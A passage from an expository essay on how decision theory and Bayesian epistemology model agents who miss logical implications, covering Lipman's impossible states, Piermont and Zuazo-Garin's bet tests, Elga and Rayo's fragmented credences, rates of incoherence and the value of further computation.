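
she weakly prefers f to g given I if and only if E[u(h(f)) | S*(I)] ≥ E[u(h(g)) | S*(I)],

where E is the expected value under μ. The theorem excepts information that leaves her indifferent between all acts. For any other I, μ has to give some probability to the possible states in S(I), since otherwise the representation would fit almost any preferences.

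This representation exists only if her preferences are consistent and, for each I, her ranking of the acts can be represented numerically. These two conditions are also sufficient if the language contains at least one self-contradictory statement. They are sufficient without such a statement if, roughly, whenever she recognises her information as equivalent to a single state, she ranks acts only by their outcomes in that state, on a utility scale with no best or worst outcome. Lipman also assumes finitely many possible states and finitely many different rankings.

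### An agent who sees simple implications

Consistency alone barely restricts the impossible states, but assumptions about how the agent reasons can narrow them down. In one of Lipman's examples, the agent *respects simple implication*, which means that whenever one statement implies another, she learns at least as much from the first as from the second. She may still miss what follows from two statements together. Lipman proves that if the language contains no contradictory statements, this assumption holds exactly when every state in S* is a union of intersections of possible states.

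The fifth state in the envelope case passes this test. States 1 and 2 share only "it is a multiple of 7", states 1 and 3 share only "it is a multiple of 13", and states 2 and 3 share only "it is not a multiple of 91". The union of these three intersections is the fifth state.

A state that includes "it is a multiple of 91" but not "it is a multiple of 7" fails the test. Only state 1 among the possible states includes "it is a multiple of 91", so any intersection that includes that sentence is state 1 itself, which also includes "it is a multiple of 7". The assumption therefore excludes the agent who sold tickets at a loss because she thought 91 was prime. But it still allows some absurd states. For example, the union of states 1 and 4 passes the test, although it contains all six sentences and so the number both is and is not a multiple of 91.

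Respect for simple implication is also a stronger assumption than its name suggests, because it can take a lot of work to see what a single statement implies. For example, "the number is a multiple of 1,022,117" implies that it is a multiple of 1,009. Few people would see this without dividing, but an agent who satisfies the assumption always does.

### Equivalent information and different choices

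The envelope case is a framing effect in Lipman's sense, since two equivalent messages lead the same person to different choices. His theory doesn't cover framing effects in which the person knows that the messages are equivalent. For example, some patients may realise that a 90% survival rate means a 10% death rate and still choose differently when a doctor mentions deaths.

People seem to miss implications in some financial choices. An annuity pays its owner an income for life, which reduces her need to save in less efficient ways for a long retirement. Luttmer, de Oliveira and Taubinsky (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Reasoning in Annuitization Decisions*, found that people underappreciated this. Many more chose the annuity when the researchers made the connection with other savings more salient or removed the need to think about it. A reminder would have added nothing for someone who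 had already worked out the connection.

Lipman suggests that contracts are another application. Suppose a risk-neutral insurer offers a risk-averse customer a policy that would leave her with the same income in every possible state. A logically omniscient customer would see that the policy removes all her risk. An ordinary customer may not work out what the clauses imply together, so her income might seem to vary across the impossible states she considers. She may then prefer a simpler policy that leaves her with more risk.

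His 1999 theory cannot represent this last application in detail. "£100 if the number is a multiple of 91" and "£100 if it is a multiple of 7 and of 13" pay the same amount in each of the four possible states. On his definition they are a single act, so the agent cannot value them differently at any one time, though someone who doesn't notice that the two conditions are equivalent easily could. He mentions a possible extension in which acts assign outcomes to statements instead of states.

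### Implications an agent misses

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin define bets on statements directly. In the January 2026 version of *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, a bet (x, Φ) pays x if at least one of the statements in the set Φ is true, and otherwise nothing. They say that an agent perceives that φ implies ψ if

(x, {ψ} ∪ Γ) ~ (x, {φ, ψ} ∪ Γ) for every payoff x and every set Γ of other winning statements,

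where ~ means that she is indifferent between the two bets. Suppose she has a ticket that pays £100 if the number is a multiple of 7, and someone offers to let it also pay if the number is a multiple of 91. If she sees that every multiple of 91 is a multiple of 7, this is worth nothing to her. If she would pay even a penny for it, she has missed the implication.

This test needs no list of objectively possible states. If her preferences over bets are transitive and she finds every bet at least as good as itself, there is a set of states such that she perceives that φ implies ψ exactly when ψ is true in every state where φ is true.

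Bets can also help distinguish between explanations of a mistake. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told subjects that Linda was a bright, outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. They found that 85% of subjects thought her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and most likely of all to be a feminist. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and others may have read "and" as "or". Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's definition gives different predictions for these two readings.

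| How she reads the statements | Is "teller and feminist" worth adding to a bet on "teller"? | Is "teller" worth adding to a bet on "teller and feminist"? |
|---|---|---|
| As a logician would | no | yes |
| "Teller" means a non-feminist teller | yes | yes |
| "And" means "or" | yes | no |

The ranking counts against the "or" reading. Someone who reads "teller and feminist" as "teller or feminist" should think it at least as likely as "feminist" alone, but the subjects ranked it lower. The other reading fits the whole ranking and involves no logical error, because a woman can be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a non-feminist one. So the test can show that an agent doesn't treat one sentence as implying another, but this may be because the agent understands the words differently.

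That explanation is less plausible for a voting experiment that Piermont and Zuazo-Garin adapt from earlier work. A subject and two computers vote for red or blue, and she wins $20 if the majority picks the true colour. Each colour is equally likely, and she sees a signal that is right two thirds of the time. If the true colour is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and otherwise votes red. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, which happens only if the colour is blue. She should therefore vote blue whatever her signal, but even after 40 rounds, 80% of subjects did not play this strategy. On this account, they missed that "my vote decides the outcome" implies "the colour is blue".

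More complicated acts can be ambiguous to someone who misses an implication. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the object at £4 and the best rival bid is £1. If she bids more than £1, she wins and pays £1. But if she does not see that the price is independent of her own bid, she may think that a bid of £4 could cost her anything from £1 to £4, and a bid of £3 anything from £1 to £3. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin propose that such an agent strictly prefers one act to another only if the lowest expected utility she considers possible for the first is above the highest she considers possible for the second. Here she thinks she could gain £0 to £3 by bidding £4 and £1 to £3 by bidding £3, so she does not strictly prefer bidding £4, even though bidding her true value is the dominant strategy. The proposal explains how a bidder can fail to recognise a dominant strategy better than it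 explains the overbidding common in laboratory auctions, because a bidder who thinks that a lower bid might lower the price has a reason to bid too low.

### Learning facts and noticing implications

Ordinary learning removes states. In the voting experiment, subjects did better when they could see the computers' votes first. If a subject sees that the votes are split, she discards every state in which they agree, and the colour is blue in all the remaining states. She will vote blue even if she hasn't noticed what her deciding vote implies. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that this kind of learning never makes an agent lose an implication she already perceived, and they connect it with the experimental finding that people reason better when there is less uncertainty.

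But people can also notice an implication without learning any new fact. A subject in the Linda experiment may realise that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. She can then count "Linda is a bank teller" as true in states where she previously counted only "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as true, without ruling out any state.

These two ways of learning can lead to different credences. The agent who thought 91 was prime had credence 0.25 in each of four states: the number is a multiple of both 91 and 7, of 7 only, of 91 only, or of neither. She now works out that 91 is 7 × 13, which makes the third state impossible. If she discards that state and scales up the others, her credence that the number is a multiple of 91 falls from 0.5 to 1/3. If she keeps the state but now counts the number in it as a multiple of 7 too, this credence stays at 0.5 and her credence that the number is a multiple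 of 7 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Both results are coherent, and the theory permits both. Which is better depends on why she had credence 0.5 that the number was a multiple of 91. For instance, if someone had told her that half the envelopes contained multiples of 91, she should keep that credence.

### Inferring mistakes from choices

Savage's theorem derives one probability function from a person's preferences. Lipman's does not determine how much credence she gives to each impossible state, because the function h can give acts almost any outcome in those states, and a change in these outcomes can be offset by a change in the credences. Suppose the agent who knows that the number is a multiple of 7 and of 13 values the £100 bet at £50. The following descriptions all fit this value.

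| Credence in state 1 | Credence in the impossible state | What the bet pays in the impossible state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −£100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | £0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | £33.33 |

The middle row is the natural choice, since the number in the impossible state is not a multiple of 91, so the bet should pay nothing. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer it. In one version of his proof, Lipman sets utility equal to money, gives every state the same probability, and uses h to account for all her preferences. He says it would be worth looking for natural restrictions on h.

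The impossible states are not unique either. One could add a state to the envelope case in which "it is a multiple of 7" is true and nothing else is settled, without changing which equivalences she recognises. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's result, the largest set of states contains every possibility compatible with the implications the agent perceives. If those implications divide the statements into finitely many classes, there is also a smallest set, which contains only the possibilities needed to explain them. Any set between the two fits as well. One can therefore infer exactly which implications she perceives, but not always which possibilities she has in mind.

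Extra states may not indicate a logical mistake at all. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No ordinary credences fit both choices, since the first requires red to be likelier than black and the second requires the reverse. Now add an incomplete state in which the ball is not red and it is left open whether it is black or yellow, and let each bet have its worst possible payoff there. With credences of 1/3 in red, 1/9 in black, 1/9 in yellow and 4/9 in the incomplete state, a £100 bet has these values:

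| Bet | Value |
|---|---|
| Red | £33 |
| Black | £11 |
| Black or yellow | £67 |
| Red or yellow | £44 |

Lipman proves that this way of adding states works in general. Even for an agent who recognises every logical equivalence, extra states can account for violations of the Sure Thing Principle. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices may dislike unknown odds, or may not have thought through the cases. The effect of presentation that Esponda and Vespa found also appears in Ellsberg's problem, which suggests that many subjects had not thought them through. Presenting the same problem in a second way can help distinguish these explanations, which one set of choices cannot do.

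Both theories also fail to describe a reasoner who runs out of time. Suppose she has time for one division. If she learns that the number is a multiple of 91, she can work out that it is a multiple of 7. If she learns instead that it is a multiple of 1,001, she can work out that it is a multiple of 91, but she has no time left to work out that it is a multiple of 7. Lipman acknowledges that this pattern is reasonable and that his first condition excludes it.

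Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's definition runs into the same difficulty. A reasoner with limited time would pay to add "multiple of 1,001" to a bet on "multiple of 7", because she doesn't see in time that every multiple of 1,001 is a multiple of 7. But if the bet also mentions "multiple of 91", she sees that the addition is worthless, because the bet now includes the step she was missing. Her preferences over these bets are therefore not transitive, which violates a requirement of the theory. This is a serious gap, because running out of time is one of the most common reasons for missing an implication.

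### Which mistakes are unreasonable

An agent can have consistent preferences in Lipman's sense without being reasonable. Lipman notes that an agent who recognises no equivalences, except that each set of information is equivalent to itself, still meets his conditions. The theory treats failing to see that a sunny and windy day is sunny the same way as failing to factorise 1,022,117, and an agent who makes either mistake can still count as maximising expected utility.

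This expected utility also differs from what an agent can expect to get. The agent who learned that the number was a multiple of 7 and of 13 took £60 over a bet she valued at £50. Given what she knew, the bet was certain to pay £100, so her choice cost her £40. Her valuation, like any estimated expected utility, explains her choice but does not measure how well her way of choosing serves her.

Lipman sees an advantage in only describing what the agent does. Critics of other models ask how a limited agent could solve the harder problem of using her limited abilities optimally. His theory doesn't assume that she solves it, so it avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. But for the same reason, she can't use the theory to decide how much to think. If she wonders whether to divide 1,022,117 by 1,009 before betting, her current preferences can't settle the question, because they already reflect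 her decision to stop thinking.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin offer the beginnings of a standard, with separate tests for whether an agent understands "and", "or" and "not" and whether she recognises logical equivalences and implications. One could demand that everybody pass the test for "and", which requires "sunny and windy" to be true in exactly the states where both parts are true. This would rule out being more confident of a conjunction than of one of its parts, without requiring anyone to factorise large numbers. The test for implications is much less suitable as a demand on real people, because an agent fails it whether the implication she misses takes one step or a thousand.

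## Partial coherence and fragmented belief

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, look for a requirement that forbids being more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny" without also obliging everyone to be able to factorise 1,022,117. Such a requirement is hard to find, and they begin with a case in which standard theory requires far too much.

Professor Moriarty has set Dr Watson a logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Experienced logicians take hours to solve it, Watson has never seen it before, and noon is seconds away. Watson then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Reading the note takes slightly more effort than answering without it.

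Suppose there are ten possible answers, Watson assigns 1,000,000 units of utility to surviving and 0 to dying, and reading the note lowers his utility by 1 unit. If he has credence 0.1 in each answer, guessing has an expected utility of 100,000 and reading the note has an expected utility of 999,999, so he should read it. But a coherent Watson has credence 1 in the right answer, because it is a logical truth. Answering without reading the note then has an expected utility of 1,000,000, so according to standard theory he should not read it.

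Elga and Rayo argue that even if standard theory describes an ideal Watson, it cannot express the sense in which the real Watson would be reasonable to look, given his limited abilities. Dropping the coherence requirement altogether would give the right verdict, since Watson could then have a low credence in a logical truth, but it would also permit the mistake about the weather.

### Weaker versions of coherence

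In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring trace logical omniscience to two familiar requirements: an agent's credence in a claim must never exceed their credence in anything it entails, and every tautology must have credence 1. Several philosophers have tried to weaken these requirements without abandoning them.

Ian Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage replaces logical possibility with *personal* possibility. Roughly, a claim is personally possible for an agent if she does not know that it is false. A personally entails B for her if "A and not B" is not personally possible. Her credences have to respect only these entailments. The agent who thinks 91 is prime regards it as possible that a number is a multiple of 91 but not of 7, so she may be more confident that it is a multiple of 91 than that it is a multiple of 7.

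Hacking put no further conditions on personal entailment. He did not even require someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, to know B, because he thought such conditions lead back towards omniscience. As a result, no entailment is so simple that every agent has to respect it. He argued that Dutch books can still push people to reason, provided the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that an agent then counts as rational as long as she is unaware of her incoherence. For example, someone more confident that it will be sunny and windy than that it will be sunny would count as rational if she had not noticed the inconsistency.

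In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber tried to explain how scientists can become more confident of a theory when they discover that it implies something they already knew. A coherent scientist cannot make such a discovery, since she was certain of the implication all along. Garber therefore defines her credences over a "local" language, which contains the sentences relevant to her current problem and everything she can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". He adds sentences of the form "A entails B" and treats each as a unit without internal structure. She can then have credence 0.3 in "the theory entails the observation" and later learn that it is true, just as she might learn that it rained.

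This approach drops the requirement to be certain of entailments that depend on anything beyond "and", "or" and "not", which includes nearly all of mathematics. But she must still be certain of every tautology in her local language, however long its truth table. Eells thought this unreasonable. Skipper and Bjerring also object that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, not because they use a small language. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that the approach cannot solve the problem about evidence either.

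In 2004, Haim Gaifman dropped the requirement that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability. He restricted the rules for drawing conclusions, so an agent's credences in two equivalent sentences can differ if the permitted deductions do not prove them equivalent. For example, an agent may have different credences in "the number is a multiple of 91" and "the number is a multiple of 7 and of 13".

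| | Requirement dropped | Requirement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | respect entailments she does not recognise | respect those she does recognise |
| Garber | be certain of entailments that go beyond "and", "or" and "not" | be certain of every tautology in her local language |
| Gaifman | give all logically equivalent sentences the same credence | respect what the permitted deductions establish |

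Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that such proposals, apart from Hacking's, are still too strict, because the limits of a real person's reasoning need not match the limits the weakened rules allow for. They also object that none of the proposals includes a theory of decision, so an agent with these modified credences would not know how to act on them.

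### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. The usual test only classifies credences as coherent or incoherent. Rounding credences to two decimal places can make an agent incoherent, and so can rounding them to ten, but the two don't seem equally bad.

A Dutch book guarantees the agent a loss, but a bookmaker can make the loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes. The measure therefore divides the guaranteed loss by an *escrow*, an amount that reflects the size of the bets:

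rate of incoherence = guaranteed loss ÷ escrow.

The escrow can be the sum of the most that the agent could lose on each bet. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely events will happen, and she rounds each probability to 0.33. A bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on each event from her for a total of 99 cents and collects $1. She could lose at most 67 cents on each ticket, or $2.01 in total, so her rate is 0.01 ÷ 2.01, about half a per cent. If she rounds to ten decimal places, her rate falls to about one in twenty billion.

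The result also depends on whose risk the escrow reflects. An agent with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three such events will pay $1.50 for tickets that return $1, a loss of 50 cents. Her possible losses on the individual tickets add up to $1.50, so her rate of loss is one third. A bookmaker who wants the highest gain relative to his own risk should sell her only the tickets on the two events she considers more likely. He takes $1.30 and pays out at most $1, so he gains at least 30 cents. He could lose 40 cents on one ticket and 30 cents on the other, so his rate of gain is 30 ÷ 70, or three sevenths, compared with one third if he sold all three tickets.

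The sixth decimal digit of pi is 2. An agent who does not know this might have credence 0.1 in each digit and so sell a $1 ticket on "the digit is 2" for 10 cents. She loses 90 cents in every consistent state. Since 90 cents is also the most she could lose, her rate of loss is 100%. The rate would still be 100% if she had credence 0.999 in the right digit, because she would lose a tenth of a cent in every state, and that would again be the most she could lose. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use a neutral escrow, equal to the stake, for uncertainty about mathematics. With this escrow, her rate of loss is 90% when her credence is 0.1 and only 0.1% when it is 0.999.

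The agent can lower this rate by calculating. Suppose she knows that pi begins 3.14159 but not how it continues. A square with its corners on a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area, or about 0.6366. She treats 2/π as an unknown proportion, starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule as random points in the circle land inside or outside the square. Her starting credences are incoherent because 2/π has the same value in every consistent state, but they will almost surely converge on the correct value, and her neutral rate of incoherence will fall to zero. This method of finding a digit is very slow. In Seidenfeld and colleagues' example, her credence that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2 exceeds 0.999 after 10¹⁶ points.

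They take such results to show that Bayesian methods can be useful to someone who is not coherent. But Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, argues that agents with imperfect credences do not always get the best results by forming new credences as an ideal agent would.

The measure also does not identify which mistakes are unreasonable. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in "sunny and windy" and 0.5 in "sunny". A bookmaker can sell her a $1 ticket on "sunny and windy" for 60 cents and buy one on "sunny" from her for 50 cents. She is certain to lose at least 10 cents on total stakes of $2, a neutral rate of 0.05. The agent who has credence 0.1 in each digit has done nothing foolish, since she does not know the digit, but her rate is 0.9, eighteen times as high. The measure depends on how much a bookmaker can win from an error and ignores how easily the person could have noticed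 it, which matters more to our judgment of her.

### How obvious steps add up

It is natural to suggest that a rational agent must respect the obvious entailments and may ignore the others. Elga and Rayo show that this is impossible for anyone with a single set of credences. An agent *respects* an entailment from A to B if her credence in A is no higher than her credence in B. Now take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, … , Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. If she respects every step, then

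Cr(A₁) ≤ Cr(A₂) ≤ … ≤ Cr(Aₙ),

where Cr is her credence. Her credence in A₁ is therefore no higher than her credence in Aₙ, so she also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, which may be far from obvious.

A long proof can be written as a chain of statements, each entailing the next, if each line lists everything established so far. If every step is obvious, an agent who is certain of the axioms and respects obvious entailments must be certain of the theorem, even if she has never seen the proof. The same applies to long calculations, because each step in working out the 10,000th digit of √2 is simple arithmetic. Requiring agents to respect only obvious entailments therefore brings back much of the omniscience this requirement was supposed to avoid.

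Allowing a small drop in credence at each step does not help much. Suppose a reasoner's credence may fall by up to 0.01 along any obvious entailment. If she is certain of the axioms, she must still have credence of at least 0.9 in any theorem ten steps away, including one she has never thought about, which is still too strict. The rule is now also too lenient, because it allows her to have credence 0.51 in "sunny and windy" and 0.5 in "sunny".

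### Access to information

Elga and Rayo avoid the problem by giving one agent several sets of credences. They develop an idea of the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who held that a person can have access to a piece of information for some purposes but not others.

Suppose two people are trying to complete the English word _ _ _ _ M T. One writes "dreamt", and the other is stuck. Both know the word and how to spell it, and both would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. But only the first can retrieve this information when looking at the blanks. An *access table* describes the person who is stuck.

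| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is a word with this spelling |
|---|---|
| working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | high |
| working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | low |

Each row contains a full set of coherent credences. Under the *fragmented choice rule*, a person should maximise expected utility using the credences in the row for her current situation. A perfectly coherent agent has only one row, so for her the rule is the same as standard theory.

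A person can have a low credence in a claim in one row without doubting the claim. The stuck solver still knows that "dreamt" is a word. If a high credence in one row were enough for belief, she would believe both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. If belief required a high credence in every row, she would not believe that it is a word. Elga and Rayo instead say that a person has a set of beliefs if the set predicts roughly the same behaviour as her whole table.

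The credences within a row are coherent, but they still leave room for logical mistakes because the row's states include worlds in which people use words differently. In such a world, the *sentence* "it is sunny and windy" can be true although "it is sunny" is false. An agent who gives some credence to such worlds can be unsure whether a complicated sentence is true, even if it is in fact a tautology. All the states are still consistent possible worlds, unlike the impossible states that Hintikka and Lipman used.

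Elga and Rayo limit this freedom by requiring *local coherence*. Whenever an agent who understands "and", "or" and "not" is attending to sentences A and B, the credences P in that row must satisfy

- P(not A) = 1 − P(A),
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

This rules out the mistake about the weather for anyone thinking about sun and wind. The conditions apply only to the sentences the agent is attending to. If they had to hold for all sentences, and she never gave a sentence less credence than one that entails it, she would be logically omniscient. For instance, if she is attending to "S" and to "W and R", she must see that "S and (W and R)" entails "W and R", but she need not see that "W and R" entails "R" unless she is also attending to "R".

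Elga and Rayo apply the same idea to other obvious entailments, which prevents the short steps from adding up. Suppose an agent can see that every multiple of 1,001 is a multiple of 91, and that every multiple of 91 is a multiple of 7, but sees each fact only when she thinks about the two numbers it involves. Her credences about a number in an envelope might be as follows.

| She is thinking about | Multiple of 1,001 | Multiple of 91 | Multiple of 7 |
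|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 and 91 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 91 and 7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

She respects each obvious entailment when she thinks about it. Yet in both situations she is more confident that the number is a multiple of 1,001 than that it is a multiple of 7. The inequality in the collapse argument applies within a single set of credences, and neither of her sets respects both steps. A person with time for only one division might also reason this way, and neither Lipman's theory nor Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's could describe such reasoning.

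The same approach explains how an expert can miss a contradiction in his own work. The logician Gottlob Frege understood the system he had invented, but he did not know it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. On Elga and Rayo's account, Frege could recognise every obvious consequence of his axioms in some situation, but the one that revealed the inconsistency became accessible to him only when Russell's letter brought it to mind.

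Elga and Rayo point out a problem with using incoherent credences in sentences instead of coherent rows. The theorist would have to decide which sentence describes an option. For example, the ring finger of a pianist's left hand is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are incoherent, using that finger can have different expected utilities under the two descriptions, and it is unclear which description should guide her. Learning raises the same problem. Someone who walks outside into sun and wind could end up with different credences depending on whether the theorist writes her evidence as "sunny and windy" or "windy and sunny".

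### Watson's bet

Elga and Rayo also use access tables to describe what happens when a person thinks. Each time she attends to some new sentences, she learns how "and", "or" and "not" apply to them. She then conditionalises every row of her table on this information, discarding the worlds where it is false and scaling up her credences in the others.

Moriarty now has an associate offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

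((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, so the bet is sure to lose £5. But suppose Watson at first attends only to the sentence as a whole. In Elga and Rayo's simple model, he treats sentences whose parts he has not considered as if independent tosses of a fair coin settled whether they were true. He therefore has credence 0.5 that the sentence is true, and the bet seems to be worth 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45. Under the fragmented choice rule, he would be rational to accept the bet if his only options were to accept or decline it.

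Moriarty is counting on a snap decision, but Watson can also think it over. He starts with the first few words and works up to the whole sentence.

| Watson attends to | What he learns |
|---|---|
| "S" and "not W" | "S and not W" is true exactly when both parts are |
| "S and not W" and "S" | "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is |
| "S" and "W" | "W and S" and "S and W" are true exactly when S and W both are |
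| "W and S" | "not (W and S)" is true exactly when S and W are not both true |
| "S and W" and "W" | "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is |
| "not (W and S)" and "(S and W) or W" | the second half of the sentence is true exactly when W is true and S is false |
| the two halves | the whole sentence is true only if S is both true and false |

Each step is simple, and together they rule out every world in which the sentence is true. Watson's credence in the sentence falls to 0, so the bet is now worth −£5 to him and he declines it.

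In this model, thinking for a while and then stopping would not have helped him. Only the last step connects the whole sentence with its two halves, so his credence stays at 0.5 until he finishes. If he had instead started by splitting the sentence into its three main parts, his credence would have fallen to 0.5³ = 0.125. The bet would then have seemed worth £7.50, and he would still have accepted it if he had stopped there.

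The coin-toss credences serve only to show that the theory is consistent, and a sensible person would be unlikely to start with them. A stranger's generous bet on a needlessly complicated sentence is reason to suspect a trick. If Watson knew that four in five of Moriarty's sentences are contradictions and gave each of the rest an even chance of being true, his starting credence would be 0.1 and the bet would seem to be worth £5.

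### Obviousness and attention

Local coherence can still ask too much. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci gives the example of a poker player who is about to receive a card from a shuffled deck and is thinking about whether it will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. She has credence 4/52 in an ace, 13/52 in a heart and 1/52 in the ace of hearts. The rule for "or" then requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be

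4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52.

But many people would need a moment to work this out, and it seems harsh to call them irrational before they have. Elga and Rayo accept the example as a limitation of their model. They say a realistic account would count something as obvious only if the person could easily see it, and they expect the details to be too messy for a neat mathematical rule.

The player might forget to subtract the ace of hearts and arrive at 17/52 instead of 16/52. A bookmaker who trades a $1 ticket on each of her four claims can then take only 1/52 of a dollar from her, or about 2 cents. Many errors that are easy to see also lead to small losses, so a limit on the degree of incoherence could not replace an account of what is obvious.

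Local coherence can also be too weak. If a person is attending to "sunny" and to "sunny and windy" as a whole, but not to "windy", none of the three conditions prevents her from being more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny". Elga and Rayo note that someone can attend to a complex sentence without attending to all its parts, as one can look at a forest without looking at each tree. This is plausible for Moriarty's sentence but not for one with only two short parts. The theory therefore needs an account of which parts a competent person would notice, or inattention could excuse the mistake it was meant to rule out. Eells's complaint about Hacking would then apply again, though less severely, because Elga and Rayo require the agent to avoid the mistake once she thinks about the parts.

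### Do access tables explain anything?

Some critics worry that an access table only lists what a person is disposed to do. If a theorist can add a row for any situation, he can fit any behaviour. For the agent who thinks 9 × 7 is 64, he could add one row giving 10,064 as her answer to 347 × 29, and a separate row for every other product. The table would match all her answers but would not explain her mistakes, which come from a single wrongly learned fact.

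Elga and Rayo reply that the rows of a good table should be specific enough to capture the person's rational dispositions but general enough to describe them systematically. This is a reasonable answer to the critics in the crossword case. Two rows are enough to predict that the stuck solver will fill in the blanks if somebody mentions dreams and the word comes to mind, that she will spell "dreamt" correctly in a letter, and that she will not be surprised to learn that it is a word. It is less clear how to find the right rows for a person whose mistakes follow no simple pattern. Her table may need so many rows that her error rates would be a more useful description.

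A deeper objection concerns the worlds in which words work differently. Frege's mistake was about mathematics, not just about what some expressions mean. He believed that every concept has an *extension*, roughly the set of things it applies to. This is false in every possible world, so no row can give it credence above 0. Elga and Rayo answer that a belief shows in many kinds of behaviour. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge looks there when she wants one, offers it to guests and says that it is there. With abstract mathematical beliefs, most of this behaviour involves saying and inferring things, so a table that assigns high credence to the right *sentences* can predict it. They add that a belief can be about sets even if it shows mainly in language.

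This answer suits Watson's bet, which pays out if a sentence is true. It is harder to apply when the outcome depends on a quantity. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to put 347 crates of 29 kg each on a platform that can hold 10,000 kg. The crates weigh 10,063 kg in every possible world that fits this description, however people there use their numerals, so they would overload the platform. If she has multiplied wrongly and thinks it is safe, her mistake is about the load. To represent this mistake with the theory, we have to assume either that she lacks access to one of the figures she has just read or that she knows only that certain sentences about the crates are true. Neither is a natural description of a multiplication error.

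### Limits on inference

Skipper and Bjerring propose limiting how an agent's credences can change as she reasons. They want a theory that allows agents to miss implications but still counts ordinary people as logically competent. In their example, an employee wants to ask her boss for a pay rise. She knows that the boss is in a generous mood only if the boss cycled to work. The boss's bicycle is not in the rack, so the employee decides to wait for another day. A theory of limited reasoners should require her to make this inference without also requiring her to settle famous open problems in mathematics.

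Skipper and Bjerring argue that one cannot model an agent who is logically competent but not omniscient by choosing a weaker logic for her credences to obey. She would then be omniscient about the weaker logic, and people miss some consequences of every interesting logic. But if her credences do not have to obey any logic, she is no longer modeled as competent. Skipper and Bjerring therefore add to the Bayesian framework a description of what an agent can and cannot infer with her limited cognitive resources. They accept that this means reconsidering some of the framework's fundamental principles.

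A limit on inference can avoid the collapse argument. Suppose a reasoner can take one obvious step per second. We could then require her to be able to reach any consequence one step away within a second, without requiring her to know at once a consequence a hundred steps away, since that would take her a hundred seconds. The limit also fits Watson's situation just before noon. He has time for only a few steps, and solving Moriarty's problem would take far more, so he should read the note.

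Elga and Rayo consider this a promising alternative to fragmentation, which they do not claim is the only solution. They think their account of obviousness could help specify which changes in credence a competent reasoner should make. The alternative would still need substantial work, because simply removing the coherence requirements leaves open how an agent should reason.

Which approach is more natural depends on the kind of failure. The person who cannot complete _ _ _ _ M T may think of the word at once or not at all, but if she thinks of it, she immediately knows that it fits. She does not need more time to draw conclusions. A theory that allows her different access to the same information describes this well. But someone who stops halfway through a long division can have every relevant fact in mind and just need more steps. Access tables can represent how far she has got, but they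 need a separate account of how many steps she can take before she has to act.

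## The value and cost of further reasoning

Someone who stops halfway through a long division could carry on, but every further step takes time and effort. In Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi, computing the digit could take more effort than the prize is worth. A reasoner can decide whether to carry on by treating further thinking as an act and comparing its expected benefit with the time and effort it takes.

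### The value of a computation

The statistician I. J. Good, an early advocate of this approach, wrote about probabilities that change because a person has thought more, without new evidence. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their central definition, in which the *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if she performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all this computing. When no computation has a positive value, she should stop and take the act that currently seems best.

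In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) lists two reasons not to compute. The agent may lose more from the delay than she gains from the result, or the result may not change what she does.

An agent can take $100 or Lipman's box, which is empty if a digit she hasn't computed is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. If her credence that the digit is 1 is 0.1 and she values every dollar equally, the box is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to her, so she prefers it to the $100. If she first computed the digit correctly, she would take the $100 if the digit was 1 and the box otherwise, which has an expected value of 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190. Computing the digit is therefore worth $10 to her, and she should do it only if it costs less than that.

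The whole gain comes from the one case in ten where the result would change her choice. Someone who already knew the digit would see no gain, because the box holds $200. But if the agent faced many such boxes, each depending on a different digit, about one in ten would be empty, and computing the digit would save her $100 on each of those.

### Errors in the computation

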